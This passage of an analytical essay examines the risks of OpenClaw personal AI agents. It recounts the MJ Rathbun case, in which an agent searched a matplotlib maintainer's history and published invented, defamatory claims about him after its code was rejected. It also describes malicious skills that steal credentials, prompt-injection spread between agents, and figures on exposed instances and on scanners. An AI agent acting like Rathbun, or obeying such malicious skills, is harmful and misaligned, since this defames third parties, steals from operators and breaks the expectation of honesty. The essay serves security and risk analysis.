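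A stranger who uploads a skill may have no such reason. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* found that the catalogue did not filter or moderate uploads. An attacker could publish under a new name and abandon it when someone complained. In Klein and Leffler's terms, a publisher with a new name earns almost nothing from trust, so even a small gain from cheating is worth more. The attacker behind the 386 malicious skills also stood to profit from the harm itself, because such skills steal from the operators who install them.

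This also makes things harder for honest skill authors. An operator who recognizes neither name cannot tell a thief from a helpful beginner, and the beginner has no quick way to prove their honesty.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Even an anonymous operator has a strong reason to be careful with an agent that holds their passwords. Self-interest gives operators much less reason to protect other people, as the volunteer programmer Scott Shambaugh discovered in February 2026.

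Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library that people download about 130 million times a month to draw charts in the programming language Python. He found a small way to make it faster and wrote it up as a task for newcomers, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that such tasks teach beginners how to contribute, in the hope that they will stay.

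An account called crabby-rathbun, identified on its website as an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, submitted code for the task. Matplotlib already required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code, so Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it in the GitHub discussion. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him on the web. It presented invented details as fact, and claimed that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom".

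The agent soon published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh wrote that he could handle one blog post, but that a similar attack could work on someone with a secret to hide. He estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post but not to his reply. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

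The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement that Shambaugh published in part, they called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. After that they sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, they told it to act more professionally.

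The operator says nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and nobody read the post before it went out. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines around it are denials, so the writer probably left out a "not". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

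The operator was careful in some ways. They ran the agent in an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. Security experts recommend these precautions, which protected the operator well but did nothing for Shambaugh, because the agent needed only a blog and a GitHub account to attack him.

The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Shambaugh's summary leaves open whether this was intended, while The Decoder treats it as deliberate. Most of what each provider saw would have been ordinary programming. To stop the attack, a provider would have had to recognise it from the requests it received, and even then it could have cut off only its own model.

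The agent ran for six more days after the attack appeared, and the operator did not explain why. Shambaugh suspects the operator saw the story spreading and was too curious about the experiment to end it. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its activity on GitHub then stopped.

### Who wrote the attack

The agent's SOUL.md file contained nothing that looked like an attempt to defeat a model's safety training. It called the agent a "scientific programming God", told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and encouraged it to champion free speech. It also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole", which the agent evidently did not follow.

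Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | It worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack 8 hours in. It produced long posts faster than a person could write them, in a style unlike the operator's. It later published an apology and attacked nobody else. |
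| The operator ordered the attack or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have invented the statement and SOUL.md, and could message the agent at any time. They waited six days to come forward and may have wanted attention. |
| A person posed as an agent, or wrote the attack with an ordinary chatbot | 5% | Nobody had recorded an attack of this kind by an agent before. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook. |

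Shambaugh also mentions that somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral. The coin could have given the operator a financial motive, but he thinks outsiders were more likely responsible.

The activity record is the firmest evidence, and it is strong evidence against a human typing everything. Shambaugh assembled it from public GitHub data, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. But it provides little evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent told once to hit back would also have worked through the night, written quickly and sounded like a machine. Shambaugh later acknowledged in the Casualty Actuarial Society's interview *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time.

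The evidence distinguishing the first two explanations is mostly the operator's own account, along with the apology and the absence of further attacks. The agent also commented that it received guidance only after the incident, but in one of those comments it claimed to have deployed itself, so they are poor evidence. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short post about Shambaugh's article of the same name, Willison (2026) thought the behaviour looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that it would be trivial for someone to make one do it. The autonomous explanation is still the most likely, but odds of nearly four to one over a directed attack seem a little too high.

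If the agent did act alone, it is unclear who wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md. Some contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment". Others read like a model's work, and OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. The operator had either written a provocative personality or let the agent write one without checking it.

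The operator's reputation suffered no visible damage under any of these explanations. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The operator's choice to stay anonymous suggests they had a reputation to protect, and they were able to keep their name separate from the agent. The case therefore doesn't show that operators have no reputation to lose.

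Shambaugh contrasts this with how the news site Ars Technica handled an error in the same week. It had published an article about the case containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site admitted the error, the reporter apologised under his own name, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. Readers knew whom to blame, and the site wanted to regain their trust.

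### Matplotlib's answer

Matplotlib's maintainers can decide whose work they accept, even though they cannot find out who runs an agent. Their *Contributing guide* now holds contributors responsible for whatever their AI tools produce. Contributors may use AI to understand the code, get ideas or check their English, but they must disclose any use of AI when they propose a change, and they may not submit output they don't fully understand. Agents may not open requests or post comments. The maintainers close AI-generated work on beginners' tasks, and they may ban anyone who harms the project or report that person to GitHub.

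Other projects have similar rules. NumPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to be able to explain their code and forbids them to use AI to write the explanation. Under webpack's *Ai Policy*, the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable", whatever tools they used. All these rules are meant to restore the connection between an action and a person, which Lerner and Tirole could take for granted in 2002.

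Enforcement is harder. Shambaugh could apply the old rule easily because the agent's website identified it as an agent. A ban on agents gives the next operator a reason not to disclose this, and an operator who loses an account can open another. The rule works best on people who want to be known as contributors to matplotlib. Shambaugh has called for a way to trace agents to their operators and for operators to be legally responsible for what their agents do.

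### Review, forks and unpaid repairs

Open projects also have strengths that the economics of reputation can leave out. Anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code, point to the exact line that contains a flaw, and propose a fix. The dozens of security changes at the end of January arrived while Steinberger was still working out how to pay his maintainers, so volunteers probably wrote many of them. According to a copy of OpenClaw's security policy, the project also set up automatic checks for passwords and keys left in the code by mistake. A company with a reputation to protect may prefer to fix such flaws quietly, or to delay the fixes if no customer has noticed.

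Volunteers cannot do this indefinitely, though. An agent can write a code change in minutes, but a person still has to read it, and careless operators use up the time of the volunteers whose reviews keep open software safe. Matplotlib's maintainers were already struggling with a surge of poor AI-assisted contributions before MJ Rathbun arrived.

Forks and rival projects offer another remedy. If an author neglects security, someone else can publish a safer version and win over the users who care about it. NanoClaw gained attention this way, including from Andrej Karpathy, whose good opinion would help a programmer's career. The rewards Lerner and Tirole describe can favour safety when the audience knows enough to ask for it. In the comments under Shambaugh's account of the operator's statement, two developers promoted their own frameworks. One advertised a system that would have held the attack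 as a draft until the operator approved it.

An approval step of that kind might have stopped the post if the operator had read the draft, but the operator had chosen an agent that would not need them and had told it to stop asking. A container like NanoClaw's would have changed little, since the agent was already running on an isolated machine.

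## How small risks taken by many people add up

MJ Rathbun's operator harmed one volunteer and wasted some of his colleagues' time. Thousands of other people were running OpenClaw agents that week, and most presumably harmed nobody. The danger such operators pose as a group depends on how many there are, how much risk each one takes, and how their failures combine.

### Sums, weakest links and thresholds

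Some harms grow in proportion to the number of incidents. When agents leak their operators' letters, ten leaks do about ten times as much damage as one, whoever causes them. Most of the mishaps described so far are like this, including the deleted mailbox and the attack on Shambaugh. Anyone who takes more care lowers the total by the harm they would otherwise have caused.

Other harms need only one careless person. Suppose several programmers hold the secret key that approves updates to a popular program, and one of their agents posts it in public. Attackers need only one copy, so the other programmers' care is wasted. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) called this the weakest-link rule and compared it with the ordinary case, in which everyone's contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person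 looks after one link of a chain.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied the idea to computer systems, using a city wall as an example. Every builder's work counts if the city's safety depends on the wall's total strength, but only the laziest builder's work counts if attackers climb over the lowest part. In his model, each person weighs the cost of taking care against their own benefit from a working system. When efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from building higher than the lowest part.

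Varian also found that larger groups are less reliable under the weakest-link rule if their members differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds taking care very burdensome. If taking care were equally burdensome and equally beneficial for everyone, adding more people would make no difference.

Hirshleifer argued that people hold back less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) and found, as the theory predicted, that people relied on others least under the weakest-link rule and most when only the largest contribution counted. But these results concern people who share in the benefit, and MJ Rathbun's operator lost nothing when the agent attacked Shambaugh. The finding about the largest contribution does apply to repairs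 of a framework's code, because one good fix protects everyone who installs it, so each programmer can wait for somebody else to write it.

Some harms appear only when enough agents misbehave at about the same time. One agent that requests the same web page over and over is a nuisance, but ten thousand can take the site down. A project's volunteers can turn away a few poor AI-written contributions a week, but if too many arrive, they may stop accepting work from strangers. People who know the limit can sometimes agree to stay below it. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, a paper on public goods with thresholds, cites research by Barrett and Dannenberg in which uncertainty about the limit made success much less likely. Operators face that uncertainty because nobody knows how many misbehaving agents a given project can handle.

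### The unilateralist's curse

Someone has to publish a framework before others can run it, and one person can decide to do that alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered what happens when each of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it, so if each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for all. In one of their examples, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia and had not, but in 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm.

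In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step beneficial. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 50 per cent in a group of four and about 97 per cent in a group of 20. The problem comes entirely from the number of people who can act alone, since nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting.

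Publishing a framework fits this model well. One release is enough to make the code permanently available, because anyone can copy it and the author cannot recall the copies. The consequences also depend much more on the code than on who uploads it. Suppose 20 programmers had each built something like OpenClaw in late 2025, and 19 had kept it private because nobody had solved prompt injection. The twentieth could still have released a similar tool in an afternoon, even if some of the other 19 had been companies.

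The model fits these developers imperfectly. It treats their errors as independent, but programmers read each other's work and so tend to make the same misjudgements. It also leaves out the fame and job offers that publishing brings, which make a harmful release more likely. The curse applies mainly to the first release of its kind. Once OpenClaw was available, publishing NanoClaw added little danger and may have reduced it by attracting people to a safer design.

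When several people could each take a step alone, Bostrom and colleagues advise each of them to act less readily than their own judgement suggests. They could discuss the matter with the others, imagine how a majority would vote, or ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it a mistake. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, a person who alone is able to act should do so whenever their estimate of the step's value is above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should wait until their estimate is above 1.

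This advice would also have prevented some good things. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a good deal of progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, cites this to argue that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too timid for other reasons. The objection matters here because the curse explains only why harmful releases happen too often, not whether publishing OpenClaw was harmful.

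The unilateralist's curse is a poor description of running an agent framework. The value of running one depends heavily on the operator, since one may give the agent a separate test account and another may connect a work mailbox on the first evening. Most operators want a tidier inbox and are not trying to judge the common good. Each additional installation adds only a little risk, and its operator can switch it off. Asking operators to imagine a vote on whether to run agents would not help either, because most would presumably vote in favor. The danger from operators comes mostly from accidents, so it depends mainly on how likely accidents are.

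### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose *n* operators each have the same probability *p* of causing a serious harm in a given year, and no failure makes another more or less likely. Each operator avoids causing harm with probability 1 − *p*. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one causes harm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is small, the chance of at least one harm depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, the expected number of harms. If the operators' risks differ, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for several agents in one installation, where the software acts if any one of them proposes an action. In the paper's experiment, the chance of a successful attack rose with the number of agents, roughly in line with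 the formula, even though the models stayed the same.

The figures in this example are invented, not estimates of the real risk. Suppose 100,000 operators each have a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of causing a harm, and one company's agent has a 10 per cent yearly risk of causing a harm of the same size. The company then cuts its risk to 2 per cent, and finally a safer model cuts every operator's risk tenfold. The last column is for a threshold harm, which happens only if there are three failures in the same year.

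| Invented case | At least one failure | Expected number of failures | Three or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators only | 63% | 1.00 | 8.0% |
| Operators, and a company with a 10% risk | 67% | 1.10 | 9.9% |
| The company cuts its risk to 2% | 64% | 1.02 | 8.4% |
| The company stays at 2%, and every operator's risk falls tenfold | 11% | 0.12 | 0.02% |

The company cut its own risk by four fifths, or eight percentage points, but the chance of at least one failure fell by only three points. For a weakest-link harm, the company's cut makes a difference only in years when no operator fails. That happens in about 37 years out of 100, and 37 per cent of eight points is about three. If there were 500,000 operators with the same individual risk, the cut would lower the chance of at least one failure by about a twentieth of a point.

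When harms add up, any reduction in the company's risk lowers the total by the same amount. The expected number of failures falls from 1.10 to 1.02, and it would fall by the same 0.08 with 500,000 operators or with none. A company therefore can't excuse carelessness about these harms by pointing out that hobbyists will cause some anyway. If its agent would have leaked a thousand customers' letters, preventing the leak protects those customers whatever anyone else does. These figures may understate the value of the company's care because they give every failure equal weight. A company's faulty agent could affect all its customers at once, while an operator's agent may reach only that person's contacts.

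The safer model has by far the largest effect. It lowers the expected number of failures from 1.02 to 0.12 and almost eliminates the threshold harm, because that harm occurs only if three separate operators fail, and each is now ten times less likely to do so.

### When agents fail together

The least realistic assumption in the example is that failures are independent. Operators make their own decisions, but their agents often share skills, settings and models. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents as running on all kinds of hardware without coordination, but able to add skills from the same public catalogue of more than 10,700 packages. Many also run with the same default settings, which leave the sandbox off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, reports that almost all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An update that made one of those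 models less safe would therefore affect many agents at once.

Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together.

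However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. This is a serious problem for the forecasting result, since a surprising event would mislead almost any forecaster. It matters less for Kim and colleagues, who looked only at questions that both models got wrong, though some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Neither experiment involved prompt injection, and the models are now old. The experiments make it plausible that one malicious email could fool several companies' models, but they don't show how often it would.

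If the expected number of failures stays the same, correlation makes a year with at least one failure less likely and a year with very many failures more likely. Suppose the 100,000 invented operators, leaving out the company, each still have a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, but half of that risk comes from a shared fault. The fault has a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 and makes 1,000 agents fail at once. The expected number of failures is still 1, but the chance of at least one drops from 63 to 39 per cent because the failures are bunched together. A year with a thousand failures, which would practically never happen if the operators failed independently, now has a chance of 1 in 2,000. A threshold harm that needs hundreds of agents is therefore a realistic danger only if something makes them fail together.

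The shared fault also makes the company's care more effective against weakest-link harms, provided the fault does not affect the company too. Years in which no operator fails are now more common, so cutting the company's risk from 10 to 2 per cent lowers the chance of such harm by nearly five percentage points instead of three.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that adding more agents does not reduce the average loss from a shared fault. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. In their model, each agent's loss is the sum of a shock that hits every agent and a separate accident that affects only that agent. In a large group, the accidents average out but the shock does not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shock has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and costs $1,000 per agent. Its average cost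 is $10 per agent a year, rising to $200 in the worst 5 per cent of years, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. The paper is preliminary and its own figures are illustrative, so it supports the reasoning but does not show how large the danger is.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider problems that spread from one agent to another. They multiply the average number of other agents each agent deals with by the chance that a compromised agent passes the problem on to each one. If the result is below 1, an outbreak dies out, but if it is above 1, the outbreak can spread to a large share of all agents. Suppose each agent exchanges messages with ten others, and a malicious message takes over the recipient 8 per cent of the time. The result is 0.8, and an average outbreak reaches about five agents. If the message works 15 per cent of the time, the result is 1.5, and an outbreak that takes hold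 reaches about 58 per cent of all agents. When the result is near 1, a modest improvement in a model's resistance to prompt injection could prevent a very large outbreak.

This calculation assumes that agents are connected at random. Most personal agents probably write to few others, which would keep the result low. But one post on a site like Moltbook can reach many agents, and a few such sites could affect the result more than the average number of contacts does.

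Insurers worry about the same thing. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's agent, but not a thousand simultaneous losses from a failure further up the chain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that a fault in a model would hit every insured business using it at once, without an outside trigger such as a storm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that agents' effects on one another could also cause simultaneous losses, and recommends "circuit-breakers" to contain them. Some of those giving these warnings have a commercial interest. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that AIUC, a company connected with a report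 that Kalinich co-wrote, would profit from growth in specialist AI insurance. But the reasoning doesn't depend on their motives, and an insurer that exaggerated the danger would also drive away customers.

### Careless operators

Real operators do not all carry the same risk. If the total risk stays the same, spreading it unevenly barely changes the chance of at least one failure, but it matters a great deal for deciding whom to influence. Suppose 1 per cent of the 100,000 hypothetical operators carry 90 per cent of the risk. If a warning persuaded all the others to take no risk, the chance of at least one failure would fall only from 63 to 59 per cent. If the careless 1 per cent halved their risk instead, it would fall to 42 per cent. Warnings on an installation screen probably reach mostly the careful operators.

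A safer model protects careless operators without any effort on their part, but only if they use it, and an operator who runs an old open-weight model at home never has to switch. In the last row of the table, all 100,000 operators switch to the safer model and the chance of at least one failure is 11 per cent. If a tenth of them kept an older model, the chance would be 19 per cent. If that tenth were the careless ones and carried half of the original risk, it would be 43 per cent.

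### Harm that stays with the operator

Many failures hurt only the person who installed the agent. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) lists loss of privacy, stolen accounts and destructive automation as the main dangers for personal users. Wang and colleagues mention a case of an outsider keeping two agents writing to each other for at least nine days, using up tokens at their owners' expense. People are entitled to take some risks with their own files and money.

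If nine out of ten operator failures in the example affected only the operator, the operators together would have about a 10 per cent chance of harming someone else in a given year. The company's care would then make a much bigger difference. Assuming that all the company's failures hurt other people, cutting its risk of failure from 10 to 2 per cent would lower the chance of at least one harm to others from 19 to 11 per cent, instead of from 67 to 64.

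The true share is unknown. The harm can also reach people other than the operator. A mailbox contains other people's messages, so a leak exposes everyone who wrote to the operator. Someone who takes over an agent can write to the operator's friends in the operator's name, or use the operator's computer to attack strangers. Following the usual security advice does little about some of these harms, as the MJ Rathbun case showed.

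## What has gone wrong with installed agents

Nobody collects reports of harm from personal agents in one place. The public record consists of internet scans, counts of malicious skills, laboratory tests and a few incidents that the people involved chose to describe. Security companies produced most of the counts, often in posts that also promoted a product. Their numbers aren't necessarily wrong, but these companies profit from alarm, which is a good reason to check what each one measures.

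### Exposed instances

Exposed instances are the easiest problem to count from outside. For Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Silas Cutler searched the company's scan data for web pages with the title of the agent's control panel. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes daily scans by Bitsight, a company that rates other organisations' security. SecurityScorecard, a similar company, found 40,214 instances, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates that report to 9 February. Three days later, Constantinescu (2026) gave a much higher total in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The latest dated count is in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines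 Did Not* (2026), by the security blog CyberDesserts, which got the figure by running its own query on Censys's data. Censys did not publish it.

| Date (2026) | Instances | Source | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control panels under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | Distinct instances on OpenClaw's usual port, added up over daily scans |
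| 9 February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine | SecurityScorecard's count, on 28,663 internet addresses |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | Constantinescu | SecurityScorecard's later count |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Instances on four ports that had just answered a Censys scan |

Much of the variation comes from what the scanners counted. Censys left out copies installed under the name OpenClaw, which was then one day old. Cruz included every instance that appeared on any of 13 days, even if it was gone the next day. SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 instances per address, so a count of addresses would have been almost a third lower.

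SecurityScorecard's count of exposed OpenClaw instances more than tripled within days. In the company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, who leads its threat research, attributes the growth to new users. But the company found the first 40,000 instances within 24 hours of starting to scan, when it probably had not finished searching the internet. If so, many of the instances it found later were already online during those 24 hours.

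CyberDesserts compares the 135,000 with its own March figure of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53 per cent, partly because operators acted on the warnings. Comparing the March figure with Censys's January figure would instead mean that exposure almost tripled. Neither comparison is sound, because SecurityScorecard and Censys find instances differently and the January query was much narrower than the March one.

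Other spring figures leave the number uncertain. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites 55,561 instances from Shodan, another scanning service. That is close to CyberDesserts' figure, although CyberDesserts says Shodan finds only a fraction of what Censys does. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) mentions over 220,000 "deployed instances", but the HackMag headline it cites is about instances exposed to the internet. Tens of thousands of agents were certainly reachable in early 2026, and possibly several times as many. All these counts predate the login check in version 2.0's set-up, so the number may be quite different now.

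### Why exposure is not compromise

An attacker who finds a control panel may still need a token, which works like a password, to get in. Censys reports that most of the instances it found required one. Cruz was less reassured, because OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a token, and versions from before the final renaming could run without one. People were still installing those versions in February.

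Cruz thinks most operators exposed their agents because they wanted to reach them from anywhere. OpenClaw's set-up offered an option that made the agent reachable only from its own computer, and operators who opened it to the internet had to satisfy or get around two further security checks. Censys likewise says access was private by default in late January. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Aikido's claim that early versions accepted outside connections by default, although the setting may have changed between versions.

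Like the totals, the figures for vulnerable instances are inconsistent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63 per cent of the deployments SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable, and that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 of them. SecurityScorecard's post gives 35.4 per cent. A gap that large more likely comes from different definitions of "vulnerable" than from changes in the data, although the company updates its public dashboard every 15 minutes.

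SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the 40,214 instances, or 1.4 per cent, to "prior breach activity". This does not show that attackers got in through the agent, although Infosecurity Magazine treats it as a sign that attacks were already happening. A breach at the same address could have happened before anyone installed OpenClaw there, possibly when the address belonged to someone else, since cloud companies reassign addresses between customers.

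There is better evidence that people were looking for a way in. Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, recorded 52 requests for files belonging to OpenClaw and other AI software between 10 March and 13 April, apparently all from one address. CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses probing the port on 31 March, of which the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 as malicious. Other software uses that port too, so some of those probes may not have been aimed at OpenClaw.

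Confirmed break-ins are much rarer in the public record. A VentureBeat story reposted by Claw Times, an anonymous site, describes a criminal offering to sell access to a chief executive's computer, with the executive's OpenClaw files as a selling point. The files were unencrypted and contained whatever the assistant had stored. The details come from the seller's advertisement and a security company that commented on it, so the evidence is weak, though the scenario is plausible.

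Falling exposure does not necessarily mean agents have become safer. CyberDesserts points out that when an operator closes the port, the agent disappears from the scans but keeps all its permissions and can still read a malicious email or run a malicious skill.

### Skills that anyone could publish

An operator who keeps an agent off the public internet can still let an attacker in by installing a skill. OpenClaw's public directory, ClawHub, lets operators share skills, and agents can add skills on their own. Anyone with a GitHub account could upload a skill, according to *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents for weaknesses.

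In early February, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, whose skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders or ClawHub's own program under a misspelt name. They prompted the operator to install an extra program first, which on Macs stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824, but the directory had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12 to under 8 per cent.

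Estimates of the share of malicious skills from the same weeks vary widely. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a figure of about 17 per cent from the antivirus company Bitdefender. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious, according to the technical report on the scan, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). The researchers did not have time to check every skill their scanner flagged, so there were probably more.

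Two later studies covered a far larger directory. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, used a scanner, test runs and manual checks to find malicious skills in a collection from April. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published the directory's own automated verdicts from the end of May.

| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
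|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share probably fell over the spring as people uploaded many ordinary skills and the directory removed bad ones, but the audits also used different standards, so the table does not measure the fall. The counts also don't measure the number of attackers, because one attacker can upload the same skill under many names. The 76 confirmed cases include such copies, and Zhao and colleagues traced most of their 627 to a few publishers.

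Nobody has published a count of the victims either. These audits counted malicious skills, but a skill can sit in a directory without anyone installing it, and an operator who does install it may recognise the trick when asked to download something else.

### Honest skills that leak secrets

A well-meant skill can also put an operator at risk. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that 283 of 3,984 scanned skills, or 7.1 per cent, handled passwords, access keys or card details unsafely. One skill, which gives an agent an email address, instructed the agent to save its access key to memory and share a link containing it. Anything in the agent's prompt goes to the model provider and may end up in logs, where a later prompt injection could retrieve it.

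Another of these skills, buy-anything, lets an agent shop on Amazon. Its instructions have the agent collect the operator's card number and security code, place them in a command, and offer to remember them for next time. Snyk describes the leaky skills as "not active malware", but *ClawdPwned* lists buy-anything among its likely malicious skills because it collects full card numbers. A careless author could have written much the same instructions as a thief. Both would put the operator's card at risk, but only the thief should be counted as an attacker.

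People can misstate figures like these when they repeat them. In its wider survey, Snyk found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills, and a critical one in 534. The flaws ranged from malware to access keys left in the text. CyberDesserts later wrote that Snyk had found a prompt injection risk in 36 per cent of all skills, but that is the share with a flaw of any kind. Snyk itself described the flawed skills as malicious in the web address of its article, although not all the flaws were malware.

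### False alarms and missed attacks

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when most skills are harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. On average, it caught 95 per cent of the malicious ones and classified 85.6 per cent of all skills correctly, better than any rival in the test. These figures imply that it also flagged about 24 per cent of the harmless skills.

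At those rates, scanning the 66,157 skills in their April collection, 627 of them confirmed malicious, would produce about 600 correct alarms and almost 16,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 25 would be right. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge, which would make this estimate too pessimistic. But the calculation shows why Zhao and colleagues also ran suspicious skills and examined them by hand before calling them malicious.

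Holzbauer and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real directories. In March, ClawHub's scanners rated 46.8 per cent of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23 per cent at Skills.sh and 6 per cent at SkillsDirectory. Many skills appear in more than one directory, so differences between their scanners probably explain much of the gap.

Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 cases in which a flagged skill belonged to a larger GitHub project, checking whether the project's documents and code gave a legitimate reason for the flagged behaviour. Only 15 cases, about half of one per cent, still looked suspicious. The method works less well against a patient attacker, who could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The researchers also found a danger that scanning individual skills would miss. Outsiders could have taken over seven abandoned projects and changed the 121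 skills that the directories listed from them, including one with more than 1,000 recorded installations.

### How ClawHub began to check skills

The people behind ClawHub responded to the reports by first adding a way for users to report a skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, would scan every skill on ClawHub. The system computes a digital fingerprint of each upload to recognise known files, according to TechInformed. ITDigest reports that the project also rescans all active skills daily, and quotes the team's warning that scanning is "not a silver bullet".

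By the end of May, ClawHub used three scanners, and a language model weighed their results and rated each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a second scanner searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what a skill's instructions would have an agent do. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that the three seldom agreed. All three flagged the same skill in 0.69 per cent of cases, and 82 per cent of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner.

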